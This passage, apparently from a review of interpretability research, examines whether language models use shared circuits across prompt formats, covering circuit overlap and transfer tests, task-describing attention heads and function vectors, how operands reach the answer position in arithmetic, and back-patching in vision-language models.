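Makou and colleagues examined the opposite case, in which circuits look different but the task stays the same. Their prompts consist of five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and the first five words again. The model has to continue with the target. They sorted words into four groups by how often each occurs in the models' training data, matched the groups for word length, and added a control group that mixed all four. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using three fresh sets of prompts for each of the five conditions.

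Circuits from different groups overlapped slightly less than repeated extractions from the same group (an average of 0.366 versus 0.385 in Pythia-1.4b). The gap was statistically reliable in every model, so someone who looked only at overlap might have concluded that common and rare words have partly separate circuits.

To test this, they took the connections that all five conditions shared as a core, added the remaining connections from one group's circuit, and measured how much accuracy rose. If those connections were specialized, they should help mainly on their own group of words. The measure is

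transfer efficiency = average gain on the other groups / gain on the circuit's own group

In Pythia-1.4b, accuracy rose by 75.6 points on a circuit's own group and by 73.3 on the others, an efficiency of 97%. An equal number of random connections added 1 point. The lowest efficiency, 81%, came from the smallest model, which struggles with the task anyway. (Makou and colleagues describe the added connections as unique to one condition. But the gains equal the whole gap between the core and the full circuit, which suggests that they added back everything outside the core.)

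Circuits still had a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points on their own group. This advantage disappeared when the researchers ablated connections with zeros instead of values from an altered prompt, so they attribute it to the ablation method. That evidence is limited, because zeros also left the larger models' circuits with almost no correct answers, so there was little advantage to measure. The circuits may still be slightly specialized, but the specialized part would be tiny compared with the shared part.

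By themselves, the connections common to all five conditions recovered 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Including every connection that appeared in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the gap in all models except the smallest. A strict intersection therefore makes the shared mechanism look much smaller than it is, because it drops any connection that a single extraction happens to replace with an alternative.

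The same pattern appeared when extraction was repeated without changing the wording. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21–27% of connections recurred in all three circuits from the same group. Yet in every model, a circuit was almost exactly as accurate on another extraction's test prompts as on its own, with accuracy ratios between 0.990 and 1.017.

Makou and colleagues also swapped the residual stream at the final position between prompts from different groups. In the four larger models, the output followed the donor prompt at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same when the donor came from the same group. The swap worked best late in the network, at layer 23 of 24 in one model, where the residual stream may already hold the answer. The result shows that the groups represent the answer in the same way, but not that they compute it in the same way.

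Tests like these are useful only if they can also detect separate circuits. The same search and transfer procedure did so in all six small transformers with separate circuits for copying and recall. The copying and recall circuits had an overlap of 0.211, compared with 0.789 for repeated extractions of the same circuit. Transfer efficiency between the two was −0.056, so the connections added for one rule did not help with the other.

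To isolate a circuit for such tests, many studies keep every outgoing connection of each selected component, including those the search rejected. In Pythia-1.4b, this looser test raised the accuracy of the five-condition core by 85 points. Two circuits could appear to transfer perfectly because the test restores most of the connections that differed between them. A test on whole heads or MLP blocks is therefore easier to pass than one on individual connections.

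Changing word frequency is also milder than switching from digits to words, because the prompts keep the same layout and length. In one model, Makou and colleagues removed the ten distracting words, which makes the prompt much shorter, and transfer efficiency was still 96.7%. They also repeated the main comparison on a grammar task, choosing between "is" and "are", with similar results. These experiments show that a difference in structure is not enough to prove that digits and words use separate circuits. They can't show that the two formats share a circuit, because neither change requires the model to read a new notation.

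### Several circuits for the same prompts

Chen and colleagues found one circuit for the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2, then searched for a different one by penalizing reuse of the first circuit's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96, an overlap of 0.041. Each circuit chose the right name every time when everything outside it was set to zero. The same procedure found pairs with overlaps of 0.05 to 0.11 on eight other tasks.

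Chen and colleagues argue that different circuits can produce the same answer because a circuit only has to raise the right answer's logit far enough above the wrong one's. Suppose 20 connections each contribute 0.5 to this logit difference, and the model answers correctly whenever the total reaches 4. Any eight connections are enough, so there are 125,970 possible eight-connection circuits, some of which have no connections in common. GPT-2 has more than 32,000 connections, compared with 20 in this example. Chen and colleagues prove a version of this argument for models whose connections make approximately additive contributions.

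Real connections don't contribute equally, though, and some of their own results suggest that a few matter a great deal. When they removed only the first circuit from the model, accuracy fell to 46%, about the same as guessing between two names, even though nearly all of the second circuit remained. Either the 96 shared connections were crucial or the rest of the model interfered with the second circuit.

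Further tests suggest that the shared connections matter most. Across 20 runs with the penalty, the search used 7,382 different connections, but only 11 appeared in every circuit. Those 11 alone gave over 90% accuracy. Three of them, which form a path from the input through the first MLP block and one attention head to the output, reached 86.7%. Removing any one of the three from the full model had almost no effect, but removing any two cut accuracy to about 31%.

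Chen and colleagues correctly conclude that no single connection is indispensable. They also found good circuits without any of the three when they searched separately on prompts with each order of the names. But their results don't show 20 unrelated mechanisms. Circuits with an overlap of 0.04 can still depend heavily on a few shared connections, because the overlap measure gives vital and marginal connections equal weight.

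The practical difficulty remains even without the penalty. Twenty runs that differed only in their random starting point had only 20 connections in common out of 6,560. With attribution patching, changing only the names in the prompts changed the selected circuit. If the same task in the same format can produce circuits this different, low overlap between formats doesn't show a real difference without other evidence.

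### Why neurons and larger components give opposite impressions

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether the same circuit appears across examples of a task, and whether ablating it harms that task more than others. They studied six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions, in five models. They found a circuit for each of 1,000 examples by keeping the top 10% of components, then defined the task's circuit as the components that appeared in the circuits of at least half the examples.

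They measured consistency as the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. For specificity they used a gap in accuracy:

specificity gap = drop on a task when its own circuit is ablated − average drop on that task when another task's circuit is ablated

The results with integrated gradients depended almost entirely on the unit.

| Circuit made of | Median consistency | Specificity gap |
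|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Individual MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits of heads and blocks were nearly the same for every example, but ablating a task's own circuit generally harmed performance on it no more than ablating another task's circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks, which may do general work that any task needs. High overlap between digit and word circuits at this level would therefore be weak evidence for a shared arithmetic mechanism, since addition and a science question share many blocks too.

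Addition was a partial exception. When a stricter rule kept only components found in every example, ablating those that were in the addition circuit but not in the one it was compared with removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. Connections seem to be more task-specific than components, since Rai and colleagues' addition circuit failed on the box task.

Neuron circuits have the opposite weakness, since they often differed between two examples of the same task. If the neurons for 44 + 22 and 31 + 15 differ even when both are in digits, a difference between digits and words may have little to do with format. De Varda and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging over many sums, which should favour neurons that matter for most of them. Different tasks shared almost no neurons, except for two sets of science questions from the same source, so a clear overlap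 between digits and words would be stronger evidence of a shared circuit at this level.

The scoring method can change a circuit more than the task does. Li and Subramani also used relevance patching, a relative of attribution patching that replaces the gradient with another backward signal. For heads and blocks, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average. Integrated-gradient circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average. Overlap figures are therefore not comparable between studies that use different methods.

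### How to read an overlap figure

Sorting some of these comparisons by overlap shows how poorly it predicts whether circuits can replace each other.

| Circuits compared | Overlap | Can each replace the other? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits for the same John-and-Mary prompts | 0.04 | Yes | Chen and colleagues |
| Copying and recall in purpose-built models | 0.21 | No | Makou and colleagues |
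| `10 + 50 =` and the same kind of sum as a question | 0.35 | Very nearly | Rai and colleagues |
| Common and rarer words in Pythia-1.4b | 0.37 | Mostly | Makou and colleagues |
| Questions about the fourth and the last of eight boxes | 0.48 | Falls short both ways | Rai and colleagues |

The overlap between two formats' circuits is useful when compared with the overlap between random circuits of the same size and the overlap between two circuits extracted from separate samples of the same format. All three measurements must use the same model, unit and scoring method. If the circuits for digits and words overlap about as much as two circuits for digits do, the search has found no structural difference between the formats. If they overlap less, the format has affected which parts the search selects, but the model may still be doing the same computation.

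Deciding whether two circuits are distinct requires testing how they function. The case for distinct circuits is good when each circuit falls short on the other format by more than the noise and ablating the parts unique to one format harms only that format. If both circuits work on both formats, low overlap is not a reason to call them distinct. If only one transfers, researchers need to check its size and what the ablation removed before concluding that one mechanism contains the other.

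## Recognising the task: instructions versus examples

Before a model can solve a problem, it has to identify the task. A prompt can state the task ("The capital city of Japan is") or leave the model to infer it from examples ("England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:"). The task is the same in both cases, but a model may do much better with one kind of prompt than the other. When Yang and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B for the antonyms of the same set of words, accuracy varied by a factor of four between prompts.

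Given "Japan", a model should answer "Tokyo" if the prompt is about capitals and "yen" if it is about currencies, so something inside the model must differ between the two prompts. Researchers call this a task representation. It causes later components to produce the right kind of answer for whichever country the prompt names, but it doesn't contain the answer itself. Studies disagree about whether instructions and examples produce the same task representation.

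### Heads that describe the task

Yang and colleagues searched for task representations with the logit lens, a method for reading a component's output as words. A model normally converts only the final residual stream into logits. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the output of one attention head in the middle of the network and lists the tokens with the highest scores. For some heads, these tokens describe the task. Head 25 in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a good example:

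| Prompt | Top words in the head's output |
|---|---|
| The capital city of Japan is | cities, towns |
| England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan: | cities, towns |
| The company that produces Mini E is | companies, firms |
| The country where Band-e Amir National Park is located is | countries, nations |

They call such a head a lexical task head if, on at least 10% of the prompts in one style (either instructions or examples), its ten highest-scoring tokens include at least one from a list of words that describe the task. The list includes "city" and "capital" for capitals, and "opposite" and "reverse" for antonyms.

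These criteria are loose. On a prompt about which instrument a musician plays, the top tokens from the same head included "azzi", "Seeder" and a Chinese character for "tomb". The head still passed because "instruments" was also among them. A head can qualify even if it fails on nine prompts out of ten. Stricter thresholds leave fewer heads. The word lists seem to matter less, since lists written by three commercial language models yielded comparable heads.

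Retrieval heads meet the same criteria, except that one of the top ten tokens must match the correct answer. On a prompt about Japan's capital, a retrieval head's output decodes to "Tokyo", while a lexical task head's output decodes to "cities".

### What the two styles share

The study covered 17 simple tasks, including translation, plurals and naming an athlete's sport, and 13 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The main results come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Yang and colleagues used only prompts that the model answered correctly, and found that instructions and examples shared an average of 73% of a task's lexical task heads. If 73% of each format's heads are shared, the overlap as defined earlier is about 0.57. Similar tasks also shared many of these heads, while unrelated tasks often used different ones.

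The same head's output can represent cities on one prompt and companies on another, so shared heads don't guarantee a shared representation. Yang and colleagues therefore tested whether the heads' outputs were interchangeable. They averaged the outputs from one style of prompt, scaled them and inserted them into a prompt such as "Japan:", which doesn't specify a task. Outputs from examples and from several wordings of the instruction raised accuracy by similar amounts. Outputs from a related task, such as naming Japan's currency, didn't have the same effect, even though the two tasks shared some heads.

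This is good evidence that the two styles produce a common signal. Inserting that signal alone recovered between 10% and 90% of task performance, depending on the task.

### Why an average carries the task

To see why the researchers inserted averages, suppose a head's output on prompt *i* has two parts:

*A*ᵢ = *t* + *u*ᵢ

Here *t* is the same on every prompt about capitals, and *u*ᵢ depends on the country. The average over *N* prompts is

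*Ā* = *t* + (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*<sub>*N*</sub>) / *N*

Averaging leaves the common part *t* at full size. If the other parts point in unrelated directions, their average shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*N*, so with 100 prompts it is about a tenth the size of a single *u*ᵢ. Any push towards "Tokyo" from one prompt is mixed with equally small pushes towards "Lima" and "Paris". If adding the average makes the model complete "Japan:" with "Tokyo", the model itself must have retrieved "Tokyo".

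An average also preserves anything else the prompts have in common, including the range of possible answers. When the task is to name a musician's instrument, the only answers are guitar, piano, violin and trumpet, so an average that merely favoured those four words could produce some correct answers without conveying the task. This is much less of a concern when the task is to name capitals, because there are many possible answers.

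For arithmetic, activations averaged over many sums with different operands could encode the task of addition but not the answer to 44 + 22. If inserting this average while the model processes a failing prompt led it to answer correctly, that would suggest that the prompt lacked a clear task signal.

### Repairing failed prompts

Yang and colleagues compared prompts the model answered correctly with prompts it got wrong. The correctly answered prompts activated more of the shared lexical task heads, and the heads' outputs were stronger on average, as measured by the length of the output vector. Adding examples to a prompt also increased both the number of active heads and the strength of their outputs. In 14 of the 17 tasks, at least one of these measures rose with accuracy.

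That correlation doesn't establish that the heads cause the improvement. More examples also give the model more information about the format of the answer, and could strengthen many other components at the same time. The repair test addresses this by changing only the lexical task heads:

1. Choose a task and collect some prompts that the model answers correctly and some that it gets wrong.
2. Run the correct prompts and save the output of each lexical task head at the final position. Average each head's outputs over these prompts to get *Ā*.
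3. Run a failed prompt, but replace each lexical task head's output with *s* · *Ā*, where *s* is a scaling factor.
4. Check whether the answer is now correct, then repeat with larger values of *s*.

Accuracy on the failed prompts starts at 0% by definition. The paper reports that scaling up the average repaired "a portion" of them, and it plots the results by task without giving an overall percentage. The 10% to 90% range comes from the test with bare prompts and is not the share of failures repaired.

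Some tasks require two steps, such as finding the country a park is in and then that country's capital. For three such tasks, activating the heads for both steps recovered 12–50% of performance. It is unclear which test this range describes, because the main text refers to the bare-prompt method, but according to the appendix the researchers patched failed prompts.

As the same intervention strengthened the task signal, more retrieval heads had the correct answer among their top tokens, and each contributed more to that answer's logit. This suggests that lexical task heads specify what to look for and retrieval heads then find it. A wrong answer could therefore come from a working retrieval head that receives too weak a task signal.

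The repair test does not fully identify the cause of failure, because replacing a head's output changes both its strength and its content. The replacement strengthens the signal if the head was weakly signalling "company", but corrects the task if the head was signalling "country". Amplifying the failed prompt's own activations would help distinguish these cases.

Scaling also has a limit, because too large a factor makes the task signal overwhelm everything else. On programming problems, Yang and colleagues activated heads that represent "Python" while the model was writing JavaScript. A moderate boost made it write Python 90% of the time. In their example, a factor of 1 left the JavaScript unchanged, a factor of 6 produced Python code inside JavaScript comments, and a factor of 10 made the model repeat the word "Python".

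### When another task competes

Some failed prompts contain evidence for the wrong task. In the earlier Bluesmobile example, the model completes the prompt "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:" with "America" instead of "Dodge". Apple produces Siri, but North Korea is both the producer and the country of origin of the Hwasong-6 missile.

Yang and colleagues compared prompts containing this misleading example with prompts that replaced it with a clear one, such as "Gmail: Google". The number of examples and the products the model was asked about stayed the same. With the misleading example, fewer heads represented the producer task, and their outputs were weaker, while heads for the country task became more active. The model therefore seems to represent both tasks at once, and its answer depends on which signal is stronger.

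A similar pattern appeared in a task where the model chooses a number from a list. In `[2, 5] → 2, [3, 4] → 4`, the answer is always the even number. In `[2, 5] → 2, [4, 3] → 4`, it is also always the first number, so the rule is ambiguous. The model chose the even number 94% of the time after the clear examples and never after the ambiguous ones. In the ambiguous prompts, heads for "first" were more active and heads for "even" were less active.

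The 0% score overstates the model's failure, because choosing the first number is a valid reading of the ambiguous examples. The evidence for the "even" heads is weaker than for the capital-city heads, because the "even" heads' outputs decode to words such as "pair", "two" and "duo", which are only loosely related to even numbers. The experiments show how a prompt can shift a model from one task to another, but the ambiguous and clear prompts are not equivalent formats of the same problem. A word problem about addition could cause similar competition between tasks if its wording also suggested subtraction.

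### Function vectors give a different result

Other researchers identify task heads by their effect on the answer, regardless of whether the heads' outputs decode to meaningful words. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found that a small number of attention heads carry a compact representation of a task shown through examples. They call the sum of these heads' average outputs a function vector. Adding it to the residual stream can make the model perform the task on a prompt without examples.

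The method starts with prompts the model solves, such as "Japan: Tokyo, Chile: Santiago, France: Paris, Egypt:". Researchers average each head's output over many prompts for the same task. They then shuffle the answers in the examples, so that Japan might be paired with Santiago, and insert one head's average output. The head's score is

score(*h*) = *P*(correct answer | shuffled prompt, *h* set to its average) − *P*(correct answer | shuffled prompt)

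A high score means the head's output helps restore the task that shuffling disrupted. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) averages these scores over 37 tasks to find heads that matter across tasks.

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extended the method to instructions. An instruction has no example answers to shuffle, so they replaced it with uninformative text of about the same length and probability. They used strings of unrelated tokens, fragments of Wikipedia articles and instructions for other tasks. For each model, they ranked the heads across about 50 tasks and used the top 20 to build the function vectors.

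In the best models, adding a function vector derived from instructions to a prompt with no instruction raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. But the attention heads used for the task were mostly different from those used when the prompt gave examples. The top-20 lists for instructions and examples shared seven heads in Llama-3.2-3B and four in Llama-3.1-8B, both before and after instruction training. Four shared heads out of 36 distinct ones is an overlap of 0.11. This is low, but two random sets of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would share only 0.4 heads on average.

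Adding both function vectors generally improved accuracy more than adding either alone, which suggests that they carry different information. Davidson and colleagues also found that in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well as adding both, so some of the benefit comes from pushing the model more strongly towards the task.

They then mixed the two methods, putting average activations from examples into the heads identified from instructions, and average activations from instructions into the heads identified from examples. The first combination usually lost less accuracy than the second. Heads that matter for instructions also seem to contribute a little when the prompt contains examples, while the main heads for examples contribute less to following instructions. This asymmetry would be hard to explain if both prompt styles used one mechanism equally.

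### The same heads in different states

The same heads can also produce different outputs for the same task when the format changes. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) gave models examples of relations such as antonyms and cause and effect in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple choice. They scored heads over all the formats together, so the same heads supplied every function vector. Yet for a given relation, the function vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly orthogonal, meaning they pointed in almost unrelated directions.

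They also searched for heads whose outputs depended more on the relation than on the format. For each head, they compared its outputs on every pair drawn from 1,050 prompts and measured whether the outputs were more similar when the two prompts shared a relation. They call the sum of the best heads' outputs a concept vector. Across four models, at most four of the top 20 concept-vector heads were also among the top 20 function-vector heads.

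To compare the two vectors, they wrote prompts that mixed examples of antonyms with examples of translation into French. Given the word "salty", Llama-3.1-70B was more likely to translate it, and gave the antonym "sweet" a probability of 2%. They then added antonym vectors from each format and recorded which token gained the most probability.

| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
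|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open-ended, French | "su", a fragment of a French word, +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice, English | opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The function vectors carried the relation along with details of the format, such as the language or the bracket before a multiple-choice answer. The concept vectors carried the relation with less of this detail, but they had almost no effect on prompts without examples. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that function vectors can start a task, while concept vectors can only strengthen one already present in the prompt. It is unclear whether the two work together during normal processing or whether the concept-vector heads are a backup.

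### How both findings can hold

The studies disagree less than they appear to because they measure different heads. When Yang and colleagues ran the function-vector method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the top 20 heads were largely separate from the lexical task heads. A model can therefore have one set of heads whose output describes the task in both prompting styles, and other heads that help perform the task in only one of them.

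The selection rules also bias the apparent overlap in opposite directions. The lexical criteria admit any head that decodes to a suitable word on one prompt in ten, which makes it easier for the same head to qualify in both styles. A top-20 list leaves out heads with smaller effects, and Davidson and colleagues found that causal effects were weaker and more diffuse for instructions than for examples, so their cut-off probably missed some heads that contribute to both. But the cut-off probably doesn't explain the whole difference, given the asymmetry between the two sets.

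Different heads can also produce a similar overall signal, because their outputs all add to the same residual stream. Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, studied this signal in models that accept both text and images. They copied the residual stream vector at one position in a middle layer, rather than selecting individual heads. The vector often decoded to the same description, such as "currency", whether the task came from text or image examples.

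Idefics2, one of the models, averaged 18% accuracy over six tasks when text examples were placed before an image query. It often described or repeated the input instead of following the pattern. Copying the vector from the same examples into the image query raised accuracy to 51%, so the text examples had produced a useful task representation that the model had failed to apply to the image. A vector from a written instruction worked about as well as one from five examples, and the average of the two worked better than either. This is some evidence that the representation is partly shared.

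Neither group claims to have found the whole mechanism. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their method may have missed a common representation. Yang and colleagues describe lexical task heads as a partial mechanism, which is consistent with those heads recovering only about 10% of performance on some tasks. Most plausibly, instructions and examples share a signal that describes the task, while other signals depend on how the prompt presents it.

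None of the 17 tasks is arithmetic, so these results don't establish why a model fails at "forty-four plus twenty-two". The wrong answer may help identify the cause. If the model answers 22, it may have subtracted, and a stronger signal for addition could help. If it answers 64, it has probably recognized the task but lost part of a number, and more information about the task would not restore it.

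## Reading the problem and carrying its values to the answer

After a model recognizes a task as addition, it still has to get the numbers to the position where it produces the answer. In `44 + 22 =`, the numbers appear before that final position, so attention heads have to carry them and the operation there, where MLP blocks can combine them. In a word problem, the model must first determine which numbers matter and what to do with them. If formats differ only in this preparation, a model could fail a word problem even though the components that add are intact.

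Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, traced how operands reach the final position in GPT-NeoX-20B, an older open model. They applied the logit lens at that position after every attention and MLP step. On prompts such as "Please calculate 306 + 136 =", the first operand was the top-ranked token after some attention layer in 49% of cases, and the second operand in 45%, at around layer 21 on average. Neither operand appeared among the top tokens after an MLP block, which is consistent with attention delivering the values and MLP blocks combining them.

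The logit lens can miss information that the model is already using, though. It showed the plus sign reliably only at layer 37, yet replacing the operator information in layer 14's attention output cut the probability of the right answer by more than 30%. GPT-NeoX solved at most 12% of sums with three operands, and in 62% of these sums the lens showed no more than one operand. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the missing operands explain the failures. But an operand that the lens doesn't show may still have arrived, since in 64% of the two-operand sums, which the model handles well, the lens showed only one operand, if any.

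### The shortest route for a plain sum

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, asked how little exchange between positions a model needs to do arithmetic. They stripped down the 32-layer Llama-3-8B while checking that it could still solve sums of the form `A + B + C =`. The stripped-down model works in three stages:

1. For the first 15 layers, no token learns the value of any other. The researchers replace each token's activation at the end of this stage with its average over many prompts that contain the same token but different numbers elsewhere. For the "20" in `10 + 20 + 30 =`, they average over prompts that begin `7 + 20`, `53 + 20` and so on. The average keeps the fact that 20 is the second number in a sum, but loses the 10.
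2. For the next two layers (15 and 16, counting from zero), the final position can attend to all the others. The other positions can attend only to themselves.
3. For the remaining 15 layers, the final position works alone.

In the last two stages, every position also keeps access to a marker at the start of the prompt, because removing that access ruins performance. The researchers found the lengths of the stages by trial and error. Performance collapsed when they extended the first stage to 16 layers or shortened the second to fewer than two.

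This sparse subgraph solved 99.5% of the three-number additions that the full model solves. Mamidanna and colleagues call that share faithfulness, so their measure counts correct answers, whereas the earlier formula used logits. They also tried four other ways to keep tokens apart in the early layers, such as running each token through those layers alone, and all four scored zero. The early layers apparently have to register what kind of problem this is, but they don't have to pass the numbers between tokens.

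Very few attention heads carry the values. The subgraph kept 95.5% accuracy on these additions with 59 of the 64 heads in layers 15 and 16 removed. Three of the remaining five attend from the final position to the first, second and third number respectively. Almost the same heads mattered when the researchers repeated the test on the full model, so the subgraph probably isn't an artificial shortcut. The narrow transfer window may be specific to Llama, however. In two older models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, the best subgraphs needed seven or eight layers of transfer and solved only 62% and 65% of the additions that the full models could.

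### What stories and code add

Mamidanna and colleagues then tested the same subgraph on two-number problems written in other formats. The full model solves nearly all of these problems in every format.

| Format | Full model, addition | Subgraph's faithfulness, addition | Subgraph's faithfulness, subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| `A + B =` | 96.2% | 0.854 | 0.987 |
| "The sum of A and B is" | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
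| "What is the sum of A and B? Answer:" | 99.9% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| "If you add A to B, you will get" | 99.9% | 0.995 | 0.905 |
| A story about John's and Jane's cookies | 99.8% | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| A Python program that prints `a + b` | 99.9% | 0.001 | 0.020 |

The subgraph works just as well when the operation is named in English, but it fails almost completely when the problem is written as a story or as code. Mamidanna and colleagues conclude that the model needs additional components to understand these formats. That seems right, and the subgraph's design narrows down where those components act. The subgraph keeps every MLP block at the final position after layer 16, so the model could have added the numbers if they had reached that position in the usual form. The failure therefore suggests that stories and code change how the numbers are carried to the final position. This is compatible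 with Naganna and colleagues' finding that symbols, word problems and code share a core of arithmetic neurons.

It is less clear that an understanding of the story is what is missing. For plain sums, the averages in the first stage come from prompts that differ only in their numbers. If the averages for the story also kept its wording fixed, they preserved the fact that John and Jane are pooling their cookies and removed only the numbers that the model had copied from one token to another. The model might copy the value 44 to the word "cookies" from the token before it, then read the number from there at the final position. Such a step is even more natural in the Python program, because the `a` in `print(a + b)` has no value until the model looks it up in an earlier line.

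The researchers also didn't repeat their search on stories or code. A subgraph with a shorter first stage or a longer transfer might work for both, so the near-zero scores rule out this subgraph but not every sparse one.

### Forming the problem before computing it

A model can fail a word problem because it chooses the wrong calculation, or because it chooses the right one but carries it out incorrectly. In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested these two skills separately. Chain of thought (CoT) is the written reasoning a model produces before its answer. One of the test problems is about Weng, who earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. The last column shows how many points written reasoning added to accuracy on GSM8K, averaged over four models.

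| Version | What the model receives | What it must answer | Gain from written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The story | 10 | 62.8 |
| Computation only | 12 × (50/60) | 10 | 58.7 |
| Expression with numbers | The story | 12 × (50/60) | 17.6 |
| Expression with letters | The story with *x* dollars and *y* minutes | *x* × (*y*/60) | 6.7 |

Without written reasoning, models with 1 to 32 billion parameters made fewer errors in forming the expressions for GSM8K problems than in computing them. Written reasoning also helped computation most. Cheng and colleagues conclude that arithmetic limits accuracy on these problems more than comprehension does.

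The comparison somewhat favours the expressions, because a model writes an expression over several tokens and gets another pass through its layers for each one, but must produce a short answer such as 10 almost at once. Even so, Llama-3 8B often failed to form the expression, getting only 45.7% of the letter versions right without written reasoning.

The ranking also reverses for easy problems. GSM8K problems take two to eight steps, but those in SVAMP, another set of word problems, take only one. On SVAMP, even the 1- and 3-billion-parameter models computed the expressions well, often better than they formed them. The story about Ana's marbles is a one-step problem, so a model that fails it while solving `44 + 22 =` is more likely to have trouble forming the expression from the story than computing it.

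Cheng and colleagues generated 3,600 short word problems and examined Llama-3 8B at the final token position to see whether the two skills are also separate within one pass through the model. Tokens for the operation, such as "+" and "add", gained strength in the attention output around layers 13 and 14. The operands followed at layers 15 and 16, and the MLP blocks began to produce the answer at layer 18. Layers 15 and 16 are also where Mamidanna and colleagues found the operands arriving for plain sums. This makes it less likely that the model processes stories on a wholly different schedule, and more likely that the sparse subgraph lacked an earlier exchange of information among the story's tokens.

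Cheng and colleagues tested this order by copying one layer's activation between stories. The donor run is a story that amounts to 5 + 3, and the target run is one that amounts to 11 − 7. If the stages are separate, the result should depend on the layer:

- At layers 13 and 14, only the operation should cross, and the target run should add its own numbers to get 18.
- From layer 15 on, the donor's numbers should start to cross as well, and the answer should shift towards 8.
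- At layer 18, the donor's whole calculation is available, and the answer should be 8.

The probability of 18 rose at layer 13, peaked at layer 14 and then fell, while the probability of 8 kept rising until it was close to 1 at layer 18. Eighteen is not the answer to either story, so the model can only have produced it by applying one story's operation to the other's numbers.

The researchers then used donor stories with letters in place of numbers. Copying from a story that amounts to *x* − *y* into one that amounts to 5 + 3 made the model favor 2 over 8. The effect was nearly the same when the two stories had unrelated wording, and copying multiplication and division also worked. Two other models, Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B, went through the same stages at later layers.

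This is strong evidence that different stories produce an interchangeable signal for the operation, which later layers apply to whatever numbers they receive. But both runs used stories. The experiment didn't copy an operation from `5 - 3 =` into a story, so it can't establish that plain arithmetic uses the same signal.

### Reading a picture instead of text

The widest gap in format is between text and images. A vision-language model passes a picture through an image encoder, which divides it into patches and turns each patch into a vector. An adapter usually converts these vectors to the form the language model takes as input. They then enter the residual stream alongside the text tokens, and the same layers process both.

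Nikankin and colleagues tested three models on five tasks, each presented in both text and images: counting objects, two-number arithmetic, naming the colour of an object from its place in a row, recalling a fact about a person or landmark, and judging whether a scene is happy, sad or neutral. The models were usually more accurate with text, although Pixtral did better with images on two tasks. Pixtral's gap on arithmetic was small because it did poorly in both forms, solving only about a quarter of the problems.

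| Text accuracy minus image accuracy, in points | Qwen2-VL-7B | Pixtral-12B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 8.4 | −16.8 | 15.9 |
| Arithmetic | 31.6 | 3.0 | 11.5 |
| Colour by position | 12.6 | −3.2 | 30.1 |
| Factual recall | 5.4 | 38.4 | 14.2 |
| Sentiment | 4.8 | 28.6 | 6.1 |

The circuit for each model, task and form was the smallest one with a faithfulness above 80%. On average, these circuits contained 7% of the components for text and 15% for images. The overall overlap was low, at 18%, but it differed greatly between parts of the prompt. When corrected for the overlap of random circuits of the same sizes, it was close to zero at the data, 12% at the question and 38% at the final position.

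Next they replaced the text circuit's components at the question with those of the image circuit and measured how well this hybrid worked on text prompts. They did the reverse for images and averaged the two scores. A score of 1 means that the hybrid works as well as the original circuit, and 0 means that the replacement is no better than a random set of components of the same size.

The question and final parts passed this test, while the data part did no better than chance. The question part passed even though only 12% of the components there were shared.

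Redundancy would explain why the two sets of heads overlap so little yet work in either format. Suppose seven heads all carry the information about what to count, and any four are enough. If the search picks heads 1 to 4 for text and heads 4 to 7 for images, the sets share one head out of seven, an overlap of 14%, but either set works in both formats. Since the exchange transfers only the choice of components, heads 4 to 7 must already have been doing useful work on text prompts, even though the text search selected only head 4 from that group.

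No such redundancy is apparent at the data positions. The components that extract "56 + 14" from a picture don't work for text, and vice versa, as expected if the model reads the two formats separately but processes them with a shared core. But the test at the later positions is easier than it sounds, because the question is the same written sentence in both forms and only the data change format. Replacing `44 + 22 =` with "forty-four plus twenty-two equals" changes the format of almost the whole prompt.

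### Back-patching

Nikankin and colleagues then tried to repair the reading stage. They compared each image token's activation with the most similar activation in the equivalent text prompt, layer by layer. The two became more alike in later layers, but by then much of the information had already moved on to the question and the final position. The researchers reasoned that a model might do better if the later, more text-like activations were available sooner. Their method, back-patching, runs the model twice:

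1. Run the image prompt and save the activations of all the image tokens at a later layer, or at a window of three or five neighbouring layers.
2. Run the same prompt again, but overwrite the image tokens' activations at an earlier layer with the saved ones.
3. Let the remaining layers compute as usual and read the answer.

For arithmetic in Gemma, copying from layer 32 to layer 5 worked best. Across all models and tasks, accuracy on images rose by an average of 4.6 points, closing about 32% of the gap with text. Pixtral's 17.8-point gain on sentiment raised that average, which would be about 3.7 without it. Repeating the procedure within a run nearly always made results worse. The method also added 3.2 to 4.6 points on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs.

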